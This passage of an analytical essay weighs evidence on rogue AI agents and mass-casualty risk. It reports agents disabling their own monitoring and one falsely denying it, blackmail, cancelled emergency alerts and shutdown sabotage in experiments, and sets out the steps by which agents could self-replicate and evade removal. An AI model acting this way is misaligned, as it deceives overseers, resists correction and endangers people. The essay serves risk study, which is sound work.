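The public knows much less about OpenAI's other incidents. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The breach shows that an agent can reach a government health system, and the three-month delay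 shows that the people responsible for a system may be unable to respond because nobody has told them.

By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. On October 20, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI thought this could be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

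Those two cases are most relevant to failed correction. People watching an agent can still stop it after it breaks into a company, but an agent that disables the monitoring makes all its later misconduct harder to catch, whatever its reason. The cases are weaker evidence that an agent wanted to escape oversight, since a badly worded instruction might have led to the same action, though it would less easily explain the false denial.

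### Persistence or an independent goal

An agent that oversteps may be too persistent at its assigned task, or it may have a goal of its own, which it would pursue across different tasks. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task in its four incidents, and AISI says its agents were trying to complete the tasks they had been given.

"Over-persistence" only partly explains the Hugging Face attack. The agents' task was to exploit a piece of software, but many spent days trying to get a good mark without doing so. Nobody had told them to pursue the mark for its own sake, and training is the most likely source of that goal. Thorstad's key-collecting agent similarly learned to value something that had only accompanied success in training. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which determination to finish a task does not easily explain.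 OpenAI lists adopting goals from other agents as a separate cause.

An agent's written reasoning isn't enough to establish what it believes. Anthropic now says it was wrong to make strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written. Experiments that change the agent's circumstances and record what it does are more informative.

| Change or observation | Expected from over-persistence | Expected from an independent goal | Evidence from 2026 |
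|---|---|---|---|
| The task has a proper solution | Misconduct mostly disappears | Misconduct continues | Unsolved tasks dominated OpenAI's message board, but some AISI agents misbehaved even with the instructions they needed |
| Someone cancels the task | The agent stops | The agent keeps acting or tries to keep its access | No clear result |
| Agents have unrelated tasks | Their aims differ | The same aim keeps appearing | Hundreds of OpenAI agents with different tasks all tried to fool the scorer |
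| The agent deceives someone | Deception helps with the task | Deception protects the agent even when it doesn't help with the task | Mostly aimed at the scorer or, in AISI's case, the maintainer. OpenAI's false denial is unexplained |

On balance, the evidence suggests that these systems behaved this way because they were too persistent in their tasks and had learned to pursue high scores. It does not suggest that any of them had its own plan for the world.

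These cases are more reassuring about takeover than about mass casualties. Nothing in them resembles the objective that Vermeer's RAND team thought an AI would need to cause extinction, but an agent that damaged a hospital's computers while looking for an answer could still kill patients. Over-persistence is, however, a fairly clear target for training. OpenAI now rewards models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely, and if over-persistence is the cause, misconduct should fall sharply.

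### Experiments on harmful choices and shutdown

Researchers can run a test scenario hundreds of times, unlike real incidents, which happen under unplanned conditions. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues placed 16 models in a fictional company, usually running each model 100 times. In one scenario, the model received information that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

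In a more extreme version, the executive was trapped in a room where he would die unless an emergency alert went out, and the model could cancel the alert. Most of the models cancelled it in at least some runs. This is the most direct experimental evidence that a model may choose to let a person die, but it tests only whether a model is willing to do so, because the researchers supplied the motive, the access and the opportunity. They acknowledged that the scenario was extremely contrived. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost none of this behaviour in the company scenarios, though the model also often commented that it seemed to be in a test.

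Shutdown experiments test one way that correcting an AI could fail. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. In these trials, a shutdown was due while the model still had a simple task to finish. Several models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown. In the worst case, this happened in 97% of trials, despite an explicit instruction not to interfere. The rates varied greatly between models and with the wording of the instructions.

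In 2025 Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind argued that earlier results of this kind came from ambiguous instructions rather than a drive for self-preservation. In their tests, resistance disappeared once they told the model that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the task. The experiments therefore give little evidence that models have a drive for self-preservation, but they do show that a model may treat an off switch as an obstacle to its task. That would be dangerous in any system whose operators rely on the switch. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 date from 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to current models.

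In a recent simulated test modelled on the 2026 Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the 30% implies for real systems.

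AISI tested whether Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 would misbehave when given the chance in simulated scenarios, and did not confirm any sabotage. It stresses that whether a model would misbehave is much harder to establish than what it is able to do.

### Do models behave differently in a test?

Artificial scenarios could understate the danger, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. When Lynch and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test. This result counts against the usual objection to such experiments, which is that a model may recognise the scenario as fiction and play along, in which case the high rates of blackmail would not be alarming.

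In the 2026 incidents the effect seems to have gone the other way. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation and used this to justify its attack. It was wrong, and real systems ran its malicious code. A model can therefore do real harm outside tests while believing that nothing is real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

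Neither result provides a reliable way to estimate from a test score how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use. A model may have recognised the test whether it behaved well or badly. Comparing models in the same scenario is somewhat more reliable, but it also misleads if newer models are better at spotting tests. This makes the disagreement between Anthropic and AISI hard to resolve.

### Missing safeguards and selective disclosure

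The developers and AISI had switched off many of the safeguards that protect the public. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* argues that testers can easily set models up to attack, and that models don't necessarily go rogue on their own. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and supporting software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. OpenAI also describes the Hugging Face attack as "an outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of events.

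The objection is a strong reason not to expect the same conduct from an ordinary chatbot, but a weaker one against the claim that models have unsafe dispositions. AISI never told its agents to deceive a maintainer, and only two of the seven models took unauthorised actions in the same test. Companies also run their newest models internally before all the public safeguards are in place, so the most capable systems may be the least protected. Even a hundredfold reduction in misconduct may not be enough if use is heavy. A hypothetical safeguard that cut the rate of serious misconduct from one run in 1,000 to one in 100,000 would still allow about 100 incidents in ten million runs.

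Outsiders must also rely on what the companies choose to reveal. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to examine only events from July 7 to 13. They spent six days at the company and could not query the main model. OpenAI could redact non-public information. The agreed scope excluded whether the attack was part of a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done something worse. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions but admit that they made some drafting decisions partly out of fear of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

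OpenAI gave them more than a thousand transcripts, invited them back twice when they found gaps in the data, and disclosed events outside the dates they covered. Selective disclosure is also more likely to hide incidents than to invent them, but it can still make rogue behaviour look more common than it is if the public hears about every dramatic failure and none of the uneventful runs. Anthropic's July search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, compared with about one in five for Mythos 5 at AISI. Many of Anthropic's runs may have offered no real opportunity to do harm, so neither figure is a general rate of rogue behaviour.

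Some critics suspect that companies exaggerate how dangerous their models are to make them sound powerful. Tom's Hardware, writing about a different incident, says Anthropic's marketing for Mythos might be "deliberately fearmongering for attention". That suspicion is reasonable for companies' forecasts and choice of language, such as OpenAI calling the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". It does not explain the attack itself, which Hugging Face detected, disclosed and reported to the police before OpenAI admitted responsibility. AISI, which disclosed the attack on the maintainer, is a government body with no model to sell. It may still have an interest in showing that its work matters, but it also had to admit that its own test had exposed the public to its agents.

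### What the absence of mass casualties implies

None of these incidents caused mass casualties, so they provide no direct evidence for the last step of the argument. Several ended because ordinary precautions worked: a maintainer refused suspicious code, a security alert led staff to the agents, and a public software library automatically removed a malicious package.

The absence of deaths is only weak evidence that such incidents will stay harmless. OpenAI's 19 cases, Anthropic's four and AISI's one make about two dozen. Even if these were independent and equally dangerous, the chance of mass casualties could still be as high as about 12% per incident, at the usual 95% confidence level. The true chance was probably far lower, because most of the known targets held data or software and did not run anything that keeps people alive. But the agents chose those targets partly because they expected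 to find what they wanted there. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, thought it might hold clues to their test.

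## How the spread of AI and rogue behaviour can combine

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's computers, so the company could end the test, change how it trains its models and tell the public what had happened. No company could do the same for a model that thousands of people had downloaded. As a model spreads more widely, it has more opportunities to misbehave, and its misbehaviour becomes harder to notice and correct.

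### More copies and less supervision

An invented example shows how much supervision matters. Suppose an agent attempts something seriously harmful once in every million runs, its developer's monitoring stops 95% of these attempts, and people who run it privately stop 20%. If the developer hosts 100 million runs a month, about five harmful attempts get through. If a tenth of those runs move to private computers, about 12 get through, although the model and the total number of runs are the same.

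Developers also cannot fix faults in copies that people have already downloaded. A developer that finds unsafe behaviour in a model it hosts can replace the model for all users at once. If the weights are public, it can only publish a better version and hope that people switch.

As AI spreads, it also becomes more likely that somebody will order an agent to do harm and leave it running. The best-known early attempt came in April 2023, when an anonymous programmer used OpenAI's GPT-4 to build an agent called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. It only looked up nuclear weapons and posted on Twitter. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that year that ChaosGPT could not make long-term plans, hack computers, or survive and spread. The project may have been a stunt, but it showed that somebody would give such an order almost as soon as the tools existed.

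By 2026, attackers were succeeding with AI agents that worked alone. *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* (Lee, 2026) describes an attacker who gave tasks to Claude Code and GPT-4.1 and let them work out the steps. The attack compromised about 400 million records at nine Mexican government agencies. Another group used swarms of agents against about 50 organisations until Anthropic banned its accounts. But a company can enforce such a ban only on models it hosts. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has seen some attackers switch to open models after running into Claude's safeguards.

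These cases are misuse rather than rogue behaviour, because the agents did what their users wanted.

### The rogue replication threat model

In 2024 METR described how AI agents could survive with no owner at all. Air, Volkov and colleagues summarise this "rogue replication" threat model in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) as one in which autonomous agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. As a chain, it has four conditions:

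1. A copy of the model runs outside its developer's control, because it escaped, somebody stole it or the developer published it.
2. The copy pays for computing power.
3. It avoids shutdown by the companies and authorities that could switch it off.
4. It makes new copies faster than people remove old ones.

Proliferation matters most to the first condition. Getting a closed model's weights out of a well-guarded company is hard, but this step is unnecessary for a model whose weights are public. METR's *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) leaves the ability to escape out of its definition of "autonomous replication and adaptation" so that the definition would still help to bound the risk if a model's weights leaked.

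The second condition is economic. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes an agent that becomes self-funding when its expected revenue covers its computing, storage and other costs. Air and colleagues estimate that renting hardware for a fairly small open-weight model costs $1 to $2 an hour, so one copy would have to earn $24 to $48 a day. Anyone else could run the same model at the same price, so competition would push the pay for honest work down towards the cost of the computing. An agent might earn more from crime, but that would also attract investigators.

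The last two conditions together determine whether the number of copies grows. Suppose each copy makes a new one every ten days. If people remove copies after five days on average, each leaves an average of half a successor, and the outbreak totals about two copies, including the original. If removal takes 20 days, each copy leaves two successors, and the tenth generation has about 1,000 members. Defenders can therefore contain the outbreak without finding every copy at once, as long as they are quick enough on average. Growth would also slow as suitable computers ran out and a larger population became easier to notice.

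### What the replication tests found

AISI's *RepliBench* (2025) tests four abilities separately: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing the model on new machines, and keeping access to them. The best of the seven models tested scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and on the hardest versions of nine groups. A task counts as solved if the model managed it at least once in ten attempts, so a model that succeeds in only 7% of single attempts would reach 50%. The models were good at buying computing power but failed completely at an identity check of the kind financial firms use.

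AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, showed a steep rise in scores. On 11 of the 20 task groups, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models from summer 2025 succeeded more than 60% of the time. The newer models were still best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install copies and keep access to machines.

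RepliBench results are more informative when a model fails than when it passes. A model that cannot do the component tasks of self-replication probably cannot replicate itself, but one that can do each task might still be unable to complete them all in sequence without being noticed.

Air and colleagues, at Palisade Research, tested more of the sequence in a single run. They told each model to break into a deliberately vulnerable computer and set up a working copy of an AI model there. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, GPT-5 in none and GPT-5.4, from March 2026, in 33%. Results for four other models show where runs failed:

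| Model | Took full control of the target | Set up a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 58% | 33% |

All the improvement between the two Claude models came after the break-in. The Claude and GPT models could not reach their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen instead. The success rates leave out runs in which the model refused. Counting refusals as failures lowers Qwen3.5-122B's rate from 19% to 7% and GPT-5.4's from 33% to 15%. But refusals offer little protection in an open-weight model, because its owner can train it not to refuse.

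In a further demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself to three machines in different countries, one after another, in 2 hours 41 minutes without human help. When the researchers tested successive copies of Qwen3.5-122B more systematically, the success rate was 9% at the second machine and 6% at the third.

Each target had no defences and one simple flaw, and the researchers told the agents where to find it. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Jamieson O'Reilly, an expert in offensive cybersecurity, compared such test environments to "soft jelly". A target also needs a powerful graphics processor, which few servers on the public internet have. Air and colleagues think finding such machines is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, the consultant Jeff Watkins says a model as powerful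 as Mythos needs too many resources to feasibly replicate itself at present.

The Palisade results are strong evidence that small open-weight models can copy themselves onto suitable, unprotected machines. They give almost no evidence about whether a copy could pay its own running costs or survive a search, because the experiment tested neither. Jeffrey Ladish, one of the researchers, went well beyond these results when he warned that the world is "rapidly approaching" the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI.

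All these tests measure whether models can replicate, and the evidence on whether they are inclined to is mixed. By late 2025, AISI had not seen any model try to replicate spontaneously. But Air and colleagues cite another 2025 study in which more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves when they had access to a computing cluster and came under operational pressure. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) adds a scenario in which an automated process keeps scaling down the services that an agent has deployed. Live Science mentions a case outside such tests, in which researchers linked to Alibaba described an experimental agent that broke out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. That agent acquired resources on its own initiative, which is part of the second condition, but the account does not mention copying.

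An AI agent's own inclination to spread matters much less if a person deliberately releases it with instructions to spread. If that person uses a capable open-weight model, the agent doesn't have to escape or develop a harmful goal by itself.

Air and colleagues also report that Anthropic and OpenAI relaxed their rules on autonomous replication while scores on it were rising. Anthropic no longer lists it among the capabilities that trigger its AI Safety Level 3 protections, and OpenAI no longer makes releases depend on it. These changes are defensible if replication is harmful only in combination with other abilities, but they leave fewer formal checks on an ability that is improving quickly.

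### Amodei's forecast of an internet takeover

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027) a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control. He thought this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

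He inferred this from the Hugging Face attack and from the pace of progress. He was struck by how far the agents had acted as a group, and thought a swarm with similar misalignment but greater abilities could have done catastrophic damage. He expects those abilities soon because AI now does much of the work of building the next generation of AI.

Some evidence supports treating the attack as part of a pattern. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had earlier left roughly 18,000 posts on a German programmers' wiki, and that researchers later found at least ten more websites that OpenAI's agents had used to communicate without permission. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Amodei that the industry should slow down, although that does not mean he accepts the forecast.

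For Amodei to be right, the next models must still be misaligned in a similar way, and a swarm of them must get onto the internet without effective safeguards. The swarm must then break into a huge variety of systems, find enough computing power to keep running, and withstand defenders' attempts to remove it. The Hugging Face attack is good evidence that the first two can happen, at least in a test with reduced safeguards, but much weaker evidence for the other three. The agents ran on computers that OpenAI was paying for, so they never had to find their own computing power.

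Security researchers focused on these gaps. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify told Sabin that taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive because it consists of so many different networks, and asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Greg Notch of Expel called the idea far-fetched and complained that Amodei had not shown how it could become reality. His complaint is fair, since the essay gives a date and a damage figure but no calculation for either.

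Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, pointed to the cost of computing. An ordinary botnet costs its owner little because it runs simple software on other people's devices, but a swarm needs AI models and the hardware to run them. A company that hosts the model can cut the swarm off. With an open-weight model, no company has that control, but somebody still has to pay for the computing.

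*Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, who finds it "completely unrealistic" that today's best models could keep reappearing around the world, because they need massive data centres and few places could host them. Speaking about shutdown in general, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of new technologies, said that an agent could run on rented hardware whose owners do not know what it is doing, so "they can't unplug you."

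Thickstun's objection is strong against a swarm that copies itself everywhere, but a swarm could also stay in a few data centres and direct ordinary hijacked computers from there. It would need far less of the specialised hardware, but defenders would have only a few places to shut down. Both arrangements have a serious weakness, and Amodei does not explain how a swarm would overcome either one.

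Two other critics disputed his reading of the incident. Vishal Misra of Columbia University said that the agents had done exactly what they were trained to do, in a test with extremely lax security, and Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade blamed negligence. They may be right, but their criticism is more about the agents' supposed motives than about the danger. Negligence can happen again, and a more capable swarm could then do more damage.

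The forecast of damage is easier to believe than the forecast of a takeover. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage by compromising a few widely used software providers. Causing $200 billion in damage, about 37 times what the CrowdStrike failure cost large American companies, would not require control of the whole internet.

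The wording also makes the forecast hard to test, because a swarm could be "capable" of a takeover without ever attempting one. If no swarm attempted a takeover in 2027, that would not prove Amodei wrong. Tests in which agents had to fund themselves and survive against active defenders would be more informative.

### Keeping models in few hands

The evidence so far might suggest keeping the most capable models in as few hands as possible. That would limit misuse and let developers monitor agents and recall faulty models.

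Limiting the spread of powerful AI would not prevent rogue behaviour inside the companies that develop it. The Hugging Face attack came mainly from an unreleased research model, so the danger arose before the model had spread. A fault in a dominant developer's training could also reach all its customers at once.

Concentration also gives a few people great power. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) covers a January essay in which Amodei himself named AI companies as a source of risk. Governments may also use or restrict the same few models for their own purposes. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes reports that Anthropic engineers were working inside the US National Security Agency on offensive cyber operations. The June order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models might keep an enemy from using them as weapons, but it could also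 keep a foreign hospital's security team from using them for defence.

Wide access to AI lets defenders choose their own tools, and it prevents any single company's failure or refusal from stopping everyone's work. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* argues that defenders must be able to make full use of AI to find and repair weaknesses. But wide access also gives criminals the same models, which they can keep using after everyone else has learned that the models are dangerous.

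Some companies try to give defenders access without publishing the weights. In August 2026 OpenAI offered GPT-5.6-Cyber to approved security professionals, and Lee reports that the model found previously unknown flaws in the engine behind Google Chrome, which Google then fixed. OpenAI can still withdraw the model under this arrangement, but it also decides who counts as a defender.

Whether one developer or several would be safer depends partly on how much the harm depends on the number of users affected. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each developer's model has a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If one developer supplies everybody, there is a 1% chance that everybody is affected. If ten independent developers each supply a tenth of the market, the chance of at least one failure is almost 10%, but it will very probably affect only a tenth of users. Ten developers are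 therefore safer if the harm is an outage that society can survive on a small scale, but one is safer if any single failure could start a pandemic.

The ten must also be independent, which is doubtful if some train on each other's outputs. A model could also leak from any of the ten companies.

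## The argument for protecting against these risks first

Restricting the most capable models is costly, and so is protecting every hospital and power company against attack. A government that pays for either has less money and attention left for fraud, lost jobs, biased decisions and whatever else AI does to people. The case for putting mass-casualty misuse and rogue AI first anyway has six premises:

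1. The possible harm is extreme.
2. Its probability is not negligible.
3. Nobody can undo the damage, or the release of a model that leads to it.
4. There will be little warning.
5. Action now would reduce the risk.
6. Taking that action would not mean neglecting other harms.

"First" here means that these risks have the strongest claim on the next dollar or the next hour of a legislature's time. Someone can accept that these risks come first and still want to spend a great deal on other problems.

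### Is the danger science fiction?

Many critics reject the first premise. Grossman (2026), in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, accepts that AI's problems are multiplying but says that none involves "a digital demon that kills us all". Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the idea that AI will destroy humanity a story that the industry has imposed. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, argues that talk of rogue synthetic minds misdirects public concern, and that utopian hype about AI relies on equally bad metaphors. FAS describes a related "mirage" view, whose holders worry more about fraud, wasted investment and distracted policymakers.

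These critics are right that no AI system has killed large numbers of people on its own initiative, and that accounts of how a takeover would end in mass death are thin. The companies that issue the warnings benefit from looking powerful. A fear without a clear mechanism also has no natural limit, so people can use it to justify almost any expense.

But the criticism mostly concerns takeover and extinction. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, distinguished these from smaller catastrophes, which it judged less speculative and closer in time. It noted that many of the smaller ones are variants of dangers the US government already prioritised, such as biological attacks and financial meltdowns. Franzen, who tells readers not to worry about AI killing everyone, is more afraid of people using AI to "oppress, hurt and kill" other people, which is a large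 part of the danger from proliferation.

A company can profit from a true warning, so its motives are weak evidence about whether the danger is real. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) suspect that industry leaders may be calling for a slowdown for self-serving reasons, but they also warn that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

### An expected-loss comparison

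Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disaster that would kill one million people has a 0.5% chance of happening each year. Another harm kills 1,000 people every year with certainty. The expected loss from the disaster is its probability times its death toll:

0.005 × 1,000,000 = 5,000 deaths a year

The disaster therefore ranks first, with five times the expected loss of the other harm. If its yearly chance is 0.05% instead, its expected loss is 500 deaths and it ranks second. The expected losses are equal when the yearly chance is 0.1%.

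The ranking depends on a yearly probability that nobody can measure directly, and waiting would hardly help show which figure is right. If the yearly chance is 0.5%, there is a 61% chance that a whole century passes without the disaster. If it is 0.05%, that chance is 95%. A century without the disaster would therefore favour the lower figure by only about 1.6 to 1, and AI will not stay the same for that long.

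The calculation also gives the millionth death the same weight as the first. A country that lost a million people at once might be unable to care for the survivors, which is a reason to give the disaster extra weight. Some people would instead give more weight to the 1,000 deaths, because they are certain.

### What 272 experts expected

The largest recent attempt to quantify these risks is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's answers and reasons between rounds. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025, asking about 24 risks over the following five years. For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

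They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue what they are doing and add no further AI-specific measures. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make sensible, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

| Risk | Mean probability of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
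| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had a probability of at least 10%. With mitigations, only five stayed above that level: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). None of the 24 fell below 5%.

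The study defined a catastrophe as more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a comparable intangible harm such as the global collapse of democracy. An expert who expected a very expensive cyberattack and no deaths could therefore have given a high probability, which makes these figures easy to misread. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opens by putting the odds at one in five that AI will acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do damage on a scale "that could kill millions", although it gives the full definition further down.

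The thresholds are also far from equal. American regulators commonly value a life saved at more than $10 million, which makes a million deaths at least a hundred times as bad as a $100 billion loss. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the examples at each level may not match.

The expected-loss comparison depends on how many people such a catastrophe would kill. A 21% chance over five years is about 4.6% a year. If every such catastrophe killed a million people, the expected loss would be 46,000 deaths a year, far more than the certain 1,000. If only one in a hundred did, it would be 460, fewer than the certain 1,000. The published figures do not separate deaths from financial losses, so they do not show which case is closer to the truth.

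Adding the top two figures together would also be a mistake. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm through misuse, misalignment or accident, so an AI-designed bioweapon could fall under both headings. The panel did not estimate the chance that at least one of the 24 catastrophes would happen.

The panel was knowledgeable but not a neutral sample. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 20% completed the survey. Other participants volunteered, and people who worry about AI are probably more likely to volunteer. Among those who gave their details, about 69% worked at universities or other research organisations, 79% came from North America or Europe, and only nine people worked at frontier AI companies. Because experts rated only their own fields, some risks had as few as 34 raters.

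Saeri and colleagues warn that their results are a summary of expert belief rather than "calibrated real-world frequencies", so the stated probabilities may not match how often the outcomes actually happen. Their panel consisted of risk specialists rather than forecasters with a proven record, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than the best forecasters do.

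Averages can add to the problem. If eight of ten experts say 0.5% and the other two say 50%, the mean is 10.4%, which none of them gave. Bates warns in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that "means are misleading" when people's uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. The mean is still the right figure for an expected loss if all ten experts deserve equal trust, but it doesn't show that almost all of it comes from two of them.

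The team's own summary, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, says that most established risk-management frameworks, including American dam safety guidelines, would class a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable". But the Delphi panel had no record comparable to the one engineers have of many dams, including some that failed.

### Should guesses guide policy?

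The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not rely on such numbers for extinction risk. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing like human extinction through AI has happened. The second is to calculate from a trusted theory, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts, but nobody has such a theory of technological progress and politics. The third is personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

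Estimates of the chance of extinction from AI vary widely. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, the median AI expert put the chance by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median among superforecasters, people with an excellent record of forecasting events such as elections and wars, was 0.38%.

A good record on ordinary questions does not show who is right about rare disasters. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. It would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell reliably which was better with one common scoring method, and about a trillion with another. In the example above, the second forecaster would expect 10,000 deaths a year from a disaster whose true yearly chance was 0.05%, and would mistakenly rank it first.

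They also argue, on democratic grounds, that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject, and that a state acting on a guess cannot justify its policy to the people it burdens. They want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk turns out to be negligible.

One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident in their own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase it. The reader agreed that policies should work if the risk is negligible, but suggested that they should also work if it is high. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that stated probabilities let people check who has been right about AI's progress. This helps with questions that will soon have an answer, but not much with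 the question of extinction.

A government that refuses to put a number on a danger must still decide what to do about it, because if it spends nothing, it is treating the danger as small. The democratic objection is strong against a ban or a licensing system, but much weaker against paying for better hospital security, which restricts nobody's freedom.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor developed the fullest alternative to the priority argument. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies without resembling a separate species. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They argue that a new ability takes a long time to change an economy because companies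 have to build products around it, reorganise work and satisfy regulators.

Attackers do not have to wait for any of that, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out in *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026). Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether society can make itself harder to damage. Programs that find software flaws far faster than any person have been freely available for years, and have become mainly defensive tools. But on the early internet, fifteen-year-olds could take down major shopping sites and search engines, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that government action might have reduced the harm.

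They call an intervention "extraordinary" if it acts on anticipated rather than demonstrated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for that harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification should be. The US government once tried to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it, and encryption later became the foundation of online banking and shopping. They argue that restrictions on AI would delay the spread of an ability by a few months at most. Governments would have to keep tightening the restrictions as models improved, so supporters should say in advance where they would stop.

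In September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) revised parts of this view in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They admitted that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are still developing and testing a model, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in a single field such as hacking. They now think agents may plausibly tip the balance towards attackers, and call for urgent action.

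They have come close to accepting the priority argument for cyberattacks. They still disagree with much of the AI safety community about rogue AI, because they reject the assumption that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic. They would identify specific dangers, such as hacking, biological attacks and military AI, and build defences against each. They also expect additional money to achieve more if spent on controlling what agents can do than on giving them better aims.

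Their critics doubt the comparison with earlier inventions. *AI is not normal technology* argues that AI could arrive gradually and still be unlike anything before it. Discussing what would happen if AI began to improve itself, the writer Derek Thompson notes that cars "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects labelling some risks "speculative" and then giving them low priority.

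The history of encryption and flaw-finding software is good evidence about tools that people operate, but weaker evidence about systems that might design their own successors. Thompson's warning, however, applies only if systems do this, so it is not evidence that they will.

### What nobody can undo

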